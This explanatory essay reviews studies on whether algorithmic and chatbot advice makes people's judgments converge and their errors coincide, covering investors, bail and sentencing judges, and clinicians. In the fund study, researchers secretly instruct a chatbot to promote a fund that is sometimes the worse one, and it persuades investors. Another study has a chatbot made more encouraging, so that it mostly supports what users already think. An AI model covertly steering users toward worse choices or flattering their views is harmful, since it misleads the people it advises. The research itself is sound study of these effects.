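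Conlon and Schwardmann had described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% of them had predicted that the chats would widen the gap. The chats narrowed it instead, most likely because the chatbot also mentioned things people had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat. But when the researchers told the chatbot to be more encouraging, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap was about as wide as it was without any chat.

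Some of the narrowing comes from the use of yes-or-no questions. Someone who would answer yes can only change to no, so any confusion the chat causes looks like narrowing. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty instead of their choices in the three yes-or-no tasks, the estimate fell from about 0.21 to 0.13.

Polarisation between two groups can fall while the overall spread of choices stays the same. Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the difference between the average choice of those who leaned one way and the average choice of those who leaned the other. Suppose four people are deciding how much of $3 to give away. Two lean towards giving little and would give $0 and $1, while two lean towards giving a lot and would give $2 and $3. After a chat, the person who would have given $1 gives $2, and the person who would have given $2 gives $1. The two sides' averages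 move from $0.50 and $2.50 to $1 and $2, so polarisation halves, but the four gifts are still $0, $1, $2 and $3.

Most of the variation in the experiment was among people who leaned the same way. If half the participants lean each way, a gap of 1.03 standard deviations between the two sides' average choices accounts for about a quarter of the variance. Narrowing that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with everything else unchanged, lowers the overall standard deviation by only about 5%. The conversations could also have widened or narrowed the spread within each side, which comparing averages would not show. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that when most people lean the same way, the gap between the sides can shrink while the population as a whole spreads out, or the reverse.

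If a judge and a colleague with opposite leanings describe the same case to a chatbot that flatters its users, they will hear different arguments. Their advice is only partly shared, so their judgments may stay further apart than if both had received a fixed recommendation. But the two judgments are still not independent in any useful sense, because each judge has mostly heard support for an opinion they already held and is not much more likely to notice their own mistake.

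### Two funds and one right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied a decision with a right answer so they could count mistakes. Investors decided how much of a regular income of 100 units of experimental money to put into an index fund in each of six periods. The investors then chose between two funds that followed the same invented index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

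The two funds rise and fall together, so only the fees determine which is better. Before any change in the index, a payment of 50 units leaves 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 in fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 in fund B. A payment of 100 units leaves 89.2 in A and 91.2 in B. Fund A is better for anyone who pays in up to 66 units per period, and fund B is better for anyone who pays in more.

One group chose without advice. Another first talked to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Without telling the investors, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. When the researchers asked it neutrally, the model picked the better fund in 99% of test cases. In a third group, the adviser was another participant, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

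The first column of figures below comes from the experiment. The other two are calculated from it for two investors who pay in the same amount, get the same kind of advice and decide separately.

| Advice | Chose the better fund | Two investors choose alike | Both choose the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 54% | 13% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 87% | 78% | 2% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34% | 55% | 43% |
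| Person promoting the better fund | 80% | 68% | 4% |
| Person promoting the worse fund | 49% | 50% | 26% |

Investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund agreed with one another 55% of the time, compared with 54% for investors without advice. But the chance that both investors in a pair were wrong more than tripled, which a regulator who tracked only agreement would have missed.

Telling investors that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank might profit from their choice had no detectable effect, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make them more sceptical. The better fund's share was 90% when the bank's chatbot promoted it and 35% when the chatbot promoted the other fund. Advisers who said they worked in finance, a smaller, exploratory group, were more persuasive than the untrained advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot.

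In the experiment, the chatbot promoted a fund chosen at random for each investor. A real bank would probably have its chatbot promote the same fund to every customer, so all the customers for whom it was the wrong fund would be misled in the same direction. Human advisers working for the same commission could do this too. But Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot's advice was more uniformly worded and more persuasive than the human advice, so customers of human advisers would probably hear more varied advice and make more varied choices.

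### When nobody says "I don't know"

When someone admits to not knowing an answer, others have a reason to look at the case again. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how such admissions change when an AI always gives an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people from Prolific answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

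The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. This let them tell excessive trust from reasonable trust, which is hard when the adviser is good because following its advice is usually sensible.

In the first experiment, people without AI withheld 36% of their answers, while people who could consult it withheld 6%. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers and found a larger drop, from 44% to 3%. In a later experiment, people without AI withheld 32% of their answers, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with AI withheld 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 out of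 100 when people could use the AI.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI less often and were right more often. In that later experiment, they still withheld only 8% of their answers, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentives but no AI. Whether people asked for the advice also made little difference. When it appeared on the screen without their asking, those without a financial incentive withheld 1% of their answers, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice.

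This matters when doubt triggers a second look. Suppose two people judge a case separately, and it goes to a senior colleague if either says "I don't know". If each says so 32% of the time, as in the later experiment, at least one would do so on 54% of the cases. At 2%, that falls to 4%. The senior colleague would receive far fewer cases just when more of the answers were wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues counted how many answers were wrong, but did not set out to measure how often different people gave the same wrong answer. In four of the five experiments, each person saw one of three recorded responses, so people's errors may have differed. The questions were also deliberately unusual. GPT-5.5 and other leading models were often right on five of the six, though they all failed on the hardest. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same extent when the advice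 is usually right. They may, since reliable advice gives people more reason to trust it, but this would cause fewer errors.

### Volunteers and professionals

Researchers recruited the participants in the apartment, chatbot, fund and film experiments from the public through Prolific. None of these participants received advice on work they did for a living. The financial professionals in the fund experiment gave advice but did not receive it. The samples also differ from the wider population. In the apartment study, 56% of the volunteers were under 35, and 59% of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a four-year degree, compared with 34% of American adults.

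These volunteers are reasonable stand-ins for the public in choices such as picking a fund. They differ from judges and doctors mainly in knowledge. Someone who has priced only ten Manhattan apartments has good reason to defer to a formula. An estate agent would start closer to the truth and to other estate agents, so there would be less disagreement for the formula to remove. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expect their results to apply least to very easy tasks, where people already agree, and to very hard ones, where the advice is poor too. Predicting reoffending is very hard, and their pilot on it found no overall gain in consistency.

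The incentives differ too, and it is unclear whether this makes professionals more or less likely to follow advice. In the film experiments, a few cents made people more careful with bad advice, so a doctor who could harm a patient might be more careful still. But doctors and judges may follow the official recommendation to avoid blame, which is hardly a concern in an online study. Professionals may also use one system for thousands of cases, and could learn where it fails if they find out which decisions were wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these effects can occur than of their size in a court or a clinic.

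The experiments are also short. In the apartment, chatbot, fund and film experiments, people made their judgments during the session, with the advice in front of them or fresh in their minds. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the first five tasks with the last five and found that chats narrowed the gap by a similar amount in both. But the same people made choices with and without a chat. If talking to a chatbot had changed how they approached decisions in general, it would have affected both sets of choices, and the comparison would not have shown it.

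To find out whether the influence lasts, researchers would have to let people work with a system, take it away, and compare their later judgments on similar cases with those of people who never used it. The result would matter to any hospital or court that hopes to get an independent opinion by asking someone to judge a case without the software. If people keep making the system's mistakes after they stop using it, a colleague who used it last month cannot give an independent opinion.

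## Do judges given risk scores decide more alike?

The volunteers in those experiments lost little by following bad advice, but judges who set bail or pass sentence decide whether people go to jail, and many must win election or reappointment to keep their jobs. American courts have also long given judges computed advice. Kentucky, for example, has used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s.

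Each defendant in court records goes before only one judge, so researchers can't use them to compare many judges' sentences for the same person, as Partridge and Eldridge did with forty-five judges on paper. Researchers instead compare how often each judge releases people. If cases reach judges nearly at random, a judge who releases 95% of defendants and one who releases 70% must disagree about at least 25 in every 100. Two judges who each release 80% could agree about everybody or disagree about as many as 40 in every 100.

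Advice can change every judge's decisions without bringing any two judges closer together. To show that judges decide more alike, a researcher has to compare how much they differ from one another with and without the advice. Most studies of risk scores test only whether judges respond to the score.

### From points to a recommendation

A *risk assessment* is a score predicting, from recorded facts, the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the one Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. A court employee interviewed each person booked into jail and went through a checklist of yes-or-no questions about past missed court dates, other pending cases, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant had a verified local address and a means of support. The answers added points, up to a maximum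 of 24. Kentucky's pretrial service had set the points for each answer with a regression on its own records, which showed how strongly each fact was associated with missing court or being arrested again.

A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of the booking, the employee phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. Judges heard the risk level but not the points, so they were told "moderate" for a defendant with 6 points and for one with 13, but "high" for one with 14.

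The risk level is a prediction, while a *recommendation* is an action that the system proposes. Kentucky had no recommendations until a law took effect in June 2011. The state then began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. A judge who disagreed only had to give the employee a brief reason, such as "flight risk." The state recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. The legislature could have used the same predictions to match what judges were already doing by setting the cutoff at about 4 points instead of 14.

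### Kentucky

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The recommendation may not have caused the whole increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. Those with 13 points got the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the cutoff and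 because more of those just above it had an earlier felony conviction. The difference between the two gaps is 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16%.

Some of the 6.2 points could still come from judges who had not been hearing the risk levels before the law. Albright estimated how many there were from the gap in lenient bail at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. That gap was 9.9 points after the law and about 2 points smaller before it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% can explain at most about 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves roughly 4.6 to 6.2, a rise of about 30% to 40% in lenient bail for these marginal cases. Albright also checked misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whom judges can recognise as low-risk without a score. Their rate of lenient bail still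 rose by about 15 points.

Albright attributes judges' shift towards the recommendation to *reduced liability*, meaning that a judge takes less of the blame for a bad outcome after following an official recommendation. Better information was not the main reason. In the model, a judge who sets money bail avoids blame for anything the defendant does later but bears a penalty for keeping people in jail. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court or being rearrested, and the judge would receive 10 units of blame if that happened after lenient bail. The expected penalty for leniency is then 1.5 units. Money bail would keep this defendant in jail half the time, and the judge treats a detention as equivalent to 2 units of blame, so the expected penalty for money bail is 1 unit and the judge sets it. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 6 units, the expected penalty for leniency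 falls to 0.9 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 15%.

Some anecdotes suggest that fear of blame plays a role. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and that a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a low bail that did not match the defendant's risk assessment. But other motives could also explain the Kentucky figures. The recommendation came from the legislature, so some judges may have obeyed it for that reason, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing.

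The model also leaves open whether judges become more alike. Take two judges who each lose 1 unit by setting money bail, as above, but who expect different amounts of blame, 6 units and 10. The first gives lenient bail when the chance of misconduct is below about 17%, the second when it is below 10%, and they disagree about everyone in between. If the recommendation cuts each judge's blame by 40%, the limits rise to about 28% and 17%. The judges then disagree about a riskier group of defendants, which may be larger or smaller than before. They agree about everyone only if the recommendation reduces their blame to the same level.

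Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, measured release from jail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. It rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The result probably differs from Albright's 15 points partly because many defendants given money bail pay it and go home. Releasing them without payment raises the rate of lenient bail but doesn't change the release rate.

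The brief also reports that, with the law in force, the median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Some judges did so for more than 70%, while others almost never did and so cannot have moved far towards the recommendation. Uptake was therefore very uneven, which can widen the differences between judges as easily as narrow them. KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice* argues that county mattered too, and that after at least seven years of compulsory scores, where Kentuckians live determines whether they stay in jail.

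Stevenson and Doleac give no such range for the time before the law, and Albright's estimates are averages over judges. The only measurement of the spread was therefore taken with the advice in place, and it cannot show whether judges' decisions became more or less alike. Albright's records name the judge in each case, so somebody could make the comparison, but they cover less than three months before the law. A judge with 50 cases in that time and a true rate of 32% could easily record anything from 19% to 45% by chance, while one with 600 cases afterwards would usually be within about 4 points of the true rate. The raw ranges would therefore narrow even if none of the judges had changed.

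### Virginia

Virginia put risk scores into its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. If the guidelines called for prison or jail for a drug, theft or fraud offence, a low enough score produced a recommendation to divert the person to a milder sentence. This was usually probation, a community sanction or, for someone bound for prison, a shorter stay in jail. The legislature hoped to divert the quarter of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk. For sex offenders, a high score instead raised the top of the recommended range.

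Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders on either side of the cutoffs, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders whose scores just triggered the higher range were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer. Judges clearly paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion.

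The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges sent fewer people with low scores to prison or jail and correspondingly more people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. Any effect on how much judges differed would presumably have faded too.

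When defendants were young, judges departed from the advice in the same direction and for the same reason. Young defendants get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. A low rate of compliance therefore doesn't prove that judges disagree with one another, since they may share a principle that the score leaves out.

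Stevenson and Doleac repeated the cutoff comparison judge by judge and found that some judges responded to a low-risk label much more than others. After the scores were introduced, the gap between black and white defendants' sentences widened in the courts where the scores had the most influence, although it did not detectably change across the state. The gap widened because black defendants had higher scores on average, and because judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same high score. The second cause is a bias in how judges used the scores, and judges who share it will make the same mistake about the same defendants, whatever the formula contains.

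According to the 2018 brief, Virginia's strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders, the most lenient almost 70%, and the median judge about 40%. County rates ran from 15% to 72%. These averages are not adjusted for the different offenders that judges in different places see. Stevenson and Doleac add that some judges may want to divert people but have few local alternatives to jail, though rates were also low in many of the most populous counties. As in Kentucky, there is no comparable range from the years before the scores were introduced.

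### Sixty-two judges and one report

Differences in local facilities and caseloads matter less when all the judges sit in one court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the bail court of a large mid-Atlantic city that first gave its judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. They used data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges worked shifts, and within a shift, defendants came before judges almost at random.

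For each defendant, the judge got a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new arrests. The report also listed facts the algorithm did not use, such as the address and a description of the charges. Judges generally decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. It is hard to find a court where judges had more similar information.

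The recommendation affected judges' decisions. Where it switched from release to detain, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. But judges still overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained. These overrides nearly cancelled out in the totals. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%, so anyone comparing only those two figures would have thought the judges were following it closely.

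The court had shown its judges the same kind of advice for more than ten years, but their release rates still varied widely. Adjusted for shift and date, the rates ran from just above 70% to over 95%, so the strictest and most lenient judges must have disagreed about roughly a quarter of defendants. Chance explains little of this range, because it would move the rate of a judge with the average caseload of about 600 by only about 3 points. Small caseloads may exaggerate the extremes, though. The range might have been even wider without the algorithm, but the algorithm was in use throughout the study, so there is no period without it to compare.

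Angelova and colleagues measured whether the overrides improved decisions. Because judges can differ in preference as well as skill, they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested again with how many of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have.

Nobody knows how the defendants whom a judge detained would have behaved if released. But defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges release almost everyone below a given score, so those judges' defendants show roughly how the whole group behaves when free. The economists plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to the point where everybody goes free.

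By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release, a rise of about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, though the margin of error is wide. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent offences, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges did worse just because they had a different goal.

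The better and the weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, but differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They were more likely to detain a low-risk defendant after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

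The weaker judges made two kinds of mistakes. They shared a bias in the weight they gave to addresses, so a second judge from the group would be a poor check on the first. Their reaction to an unrelated arrest was noise, because it depended on who happened to be on duty when the news came in. Following the algorithm would have removed both kinds of mistakes, but also the benefit of the better judges' knowledge. A court that only tried to reduce overrides would lose that knowledge, and it could not tell from the number of overrides which judges should keep making them.

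Public pressure can push many judges towards the same recommendation at once. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), a later study of bail judges facing partisan elections, found that those up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Afterwards their decisions went back to normal, and there was little change in misconduct. This fits the idea of reduced liability, because releasing someone against advice is riskier for a judge shortly before an election, and a judge who follows the advice can cite it to defend the decision.

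Two judges running for re-election may well agree more about high-risk defendants when the election is near, though they may agree less with colleagues who are not on the ballot. The extra agreement would have little to do with the defendants, whose risk does not depend on the election date.

### One judge in Wisconsin

The studies so far relied on cutoffs, changes in the law and the rotation of judges. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial, which gives a much cleaner comparison of decisions made with and without the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the design. A court employee numbered each case as it came in, and the number determined whether the judge saw the risk assessment. Nobody else could predict the numbers, so the assignment was in effect random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest,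 and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's home, job and family.

The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 American counties use. It is based on a defendant's age and criminal history, and it gives separate scores for the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation and can account for a county's resources and tolerance for risk. Judges in two counties can therefore get different advice about defendants with the same scores.

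Judges in Dane County chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 943 cases in which the judge did not see the assessment and 948 in which the judge did, and they could work out the recommendation for both groups. The figures below are calculated from their counts.

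| Share of cases | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the assessment raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, rose from about 0.30 to 0.43. The share of people who had to post cash hardly changed, because the judge became harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. Most of the studies above compare judges' overall rates, which would not have revealed the increase in agreement.

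Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge made wrong decisions at the same rate with the assessment as without it. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash from someone who would have behaved well or released without deposit someone who did not. The recommendations alone did worse than the judge on missed hearings and new violent crime.

This comparison differs in an important way from the mid-Atlantic one, whose result looks like the opposite. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they evaluated only how well defendants were ranked by risk, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the ranking and the cutoff together. In Dane County the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge required it in about 25%. Because most defendants do not commit a violent crime or miss court, a harsher rule will produce more false alarms even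 if it ranks people by risk just as well. The two studies also involved different tools and different judges.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the first analysis of the trial looked at a single judge, which simplified the statistics. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data. The trial is the most rigorous of the four studies, but because it had only one judge, it is also the only one that cannot show whether risk scores make judges decide more alike. The 2025 paper used the trial's records to simulate several judges and see how their habits might distort an experiment's results. The simulation is useful for planning a trial, but its judges respond to the score as the researchers assumed they would.

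*Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar but broader trial in four Utah counties, where a judge makes the first release decision from written files in an online system. The researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw each defendant's assessment, and they could see everything the judge saw. If enough judges each handled enough cases of both kinds, the trial's records could show how much release rates varied from judge to judge with and without the assessment. That comparison is missing for Kentucky, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city.

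Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model deciding alone in place of the Dane County judge, and it classified defendants less well than the judge did. Their paper dates from October 2024, and later models might do better. Neither this result nor the trial's result for a fixed score necessarily applies to a judge who consults a language model, because the judge can reject the model's answer and can also phrase the question in a way that invites a particular one.

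### What sentencing guidelines did

Sentencing guidelines are an older kind of shared advice. Like risk scores, they start from recorded facts, such as the offence and the criminal record, which they turn into a recommended sentence. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared sentencing before and after the federal guidelines and found that the gap between typical federal judges narrowed. The risk-score studies lack this type of result.

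Risk scores are unlikely to narrow the gap between judges as the federal sentencing guidelines did. Those guidelines were binding when the gap narrowed, and a judge needed an accepted reason to go outside the range, whereas a Kentucky judge could override the risk score's recommendation by saying two words on the telephone. Stevenson and Doleac make a related point about elections. Judges tend to pass harsher sentences as a vote approaches, but guidelines that cap the sentence limit the increase. A binding cap limits the strictest judges whether or not they agree with it, while advice mostly affects judges who are willing to follow it. TRAC found wide differences in some courthouses long after the Supreme Court made the federal guidelines advisory in 2005.

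Advisory guidelines still influence sentences. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used arithmetic errors on sentencing worksheets to study this influence. When an error made the recommendation too high or too low for the facts, the judge's sentence tended to move in the same direction, so two defendants with the same offence and record could get different sentences.

Slips like these each affect one defendant, so they add noise. An error in the formula's weights would affect the scores of all similar defendants, and the judges who relied most on the score would share that error.

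## Do clinicians shown the same AI output agree more, and err together?

In a *reader study*, several clinicians interpret the same set of images with and without software. Each clinician usually reads the whole set twice, a few weeks apart, so that the first answers fade from memory. Careful studies randomize which clinicians start with the software, so that practice does not favour either reading. The researchers also need a correct answer for every image, the *reference standard*, which may come from a biopsy or from experts who settle on a diagnosis together. They can then measure agreement, accuracy and shared errors on the same cases.

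### Eight pathologists and 115 slides

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight French pathologists 115 slides of biopsies from the larynx. Each slide showed normal tissue, mildly abnormal tissue (low-grade dysplasia), severely abnormal tissue (high-grade dysplasia) or invasive cancer. The pathologists read the slides twice, once with the output of a model that the same team had published in 2023. The model proposed a grade, with a confidence score and a map of the areas that had most influenced it.

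With the software, average agreement between two pathologists (kappa) rose from 0.616 to 0.736. Accuracy rose less. The pathologists correctly told invasive cancer apart from everything else on 90.2% of slides without the software and 92.7% with it, and the gains on the other three grades were small enough to be due to chance. The model was trained on slides from the same Paris hospital that supplied the test slides, so it may do worse elsewhere.

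Eight pathologists each read 39 slides that showed invasive cancer. They missed the cancer in about 54 of the 312 readings on their own and in 35 with the software. Of those 35 misses, 19 were on the six slides where the model had also missed the cancer. With the software, the pathologists missed the cancer in 40% of their readings of those six slides, but in only about 6% of their readings of the other 33.

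Hard slides explain much of this pattern. Some of the six were badly cut or crushed, and one had cancer growing under a normal-looking surface. In 14 of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had also missed the cancer without the software. In the other five, the pathologist had found the cancer without the software but missed it after seeing the model's grade.

The concentration of misses makes a second opinion less useful. A pathologist using the software misses about 11% of cancers. But if the model's misses are the only reason pathologists' misses overlap, a colleague using the same software will miss about 24% of the cancers the first pathologist missed. A hospital that relied on the 11% would overestimate how many of those cancers the colleague would catch.

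The software did not clearly make this worse. Without it, each pathologist missed about 17% of cancers, so a colleague would also miss a cancer that one of them had missed at least 17% of the time, and more often on hard slides. Two pathologists working without the software would therefore both miss at least 3% of all cancers, compared with about 2.7% for two using it. With the software, the pathologists' judgments became more accurate and more alike, and the share of cancers that both missed probably did not rise.

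The model had given all six of its missed cancers a low confidence score. The less experienced pathologists followed the model anyway, and called some cancers low-grade dysplasia or even normal. Specialists who missed the same cancers chose high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that a written guide and a video tutorial were not enough to make people use the score, and suggest a pop-up warning.

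### Agreement with and without accuracy

Other reader studies differ in how much accuracy came with the agreement. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested seven British radiologists on 107 X-ray examinations of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians looked for broken hips in children. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists score 50 breast cancers for Ki67, a protein that marks dividing cells. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists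 score the prostate scans of 100 men.

The researchers calculated kappa in different ways, so the table's kappa values are comparable within a row but not between rows. Two rows give accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen diseased case more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Study | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
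|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larynx biopsies, 8 readers (Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Fractures in fragile bones, 7 readers (Pauling and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| Children's hips, 5 readers (*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*) | 0.49 | 0.61 | AUC 0.735 (junior readers) | AUC 0.818 (junior readers) |
| Ki67 in breast cancer, 2 readers (Solass and colleagues) | 0.58 | 1.00 | Not measured | Not measured |
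| Prostate scans, 6 readers (Ponsiglione and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.57 | AUC 0.86 | AUC 0.87 |

The software in the fracture study, the version of Milvue's SmartUrgences that the radiologists had in 2023, was less accurate than they were. By itself it was right on 74.8% of examinations. It helped because it made different mistakes. The radiologists tended to see fractures that were not there, perhaps because missing one is so serious for these children, while the software tended to miss real ones. When radiologists had marked a fracture and the software had not, they looked again, and their false alarms fell from about 10 to about 5 of the 42 examinations without a fracture.

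In the same second look, the radiologists also adopted some of the software's mistakes. The average radiologist withdrew about 35 marks in line with the software, and about 16 of those marks had been on real fractures. Of the 206 fractures, the average radiologist missed 41 alone and 47 with the software. The software itself missed 80. Accuracy by examination doesn't reflect this loss, because a radiologist who finds one fracture out of three still gets the examination right. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because all seven radiologists read without the software first.

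In the Ki67 study, software called HALO Breast IHC AI counted stained cells. Without it, the two pathologists agreed on whether Ki67 was high or low, using a 15% cutoff, for 79% of tumours. With it, they agreed on all of them. Agreement among three medical students with two hours of training rose from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.92. But on 11 of the 50 tumours, the software's class differed from the one in the original hospital report, which two pathologists had signed, and nobody established which was right. Solass and colleagues acknowledge that their readers may have anchored on the software's figure. Indica Labs, which makes the software, employs some of the researchers.

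A machine may well count cells more accurately than a person can estimate them, so copying its count could be sensible. But two pathologists who copy the same count will both repeat any error in it.

Any gain in agreement may also be limited to clinicians in the same hospital. *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* covers PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors decide which patients should get immunotherapy. Six pathologists working without AI agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.662. One algorithm agreed with their median score at 0.551 and another at only 0.160. If two hospitals bought different algorithms, pathologists might agree more within each hospital but less between them.

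In the prostate study, each radiologist scored a scan, then immediately looked at the output of a Siemens product and could revise the score. They changed only 35 of 600 scores, so they gave the advice almost no weight, and their judgments could hardly have converged. The changes were not obviously improvements either, since five of the 15 scans they moved to a lower score showed significant cancer.

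Ponsiglione and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same Siemens platform in which kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Its readers had a gap between the two sessions, so their own scores weren't fresh when they saw the software's. The gap may not fully explain the difference in results, because the earlier study also used older scoring rules and a different reference standard.

### Who follows the software

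The prostate readers almost uniformly ignored the advice. In larger groups, radiologists vary widely in how they respond to advice, and Chan and colleagues found that radiologists also differ in skill without AI.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists showed *automation neglect*, meaning that they gave the predictions less weight than the AI's accuracy warranted. People who move only a short way towards good advice normally still gain a little, but the radiologists may have offset that gain by double-counting what they could already see on the X-ray.

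An average effect of zero can also hide gains for some radiologists and losses for others. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists doing 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. They found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how the software would affect a radiologist.

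This seems to contradict the hip-fracture study, where each of the three junior readers improved significantly. But three readers are weak evidence about junior clinicians, and the task was different. If Yu and colleagues are right, a hospital that gives the software only to junior staff, hoping they will catch up with the others, will help some and may make others worse. The gap between the best and worst readers could then grow.

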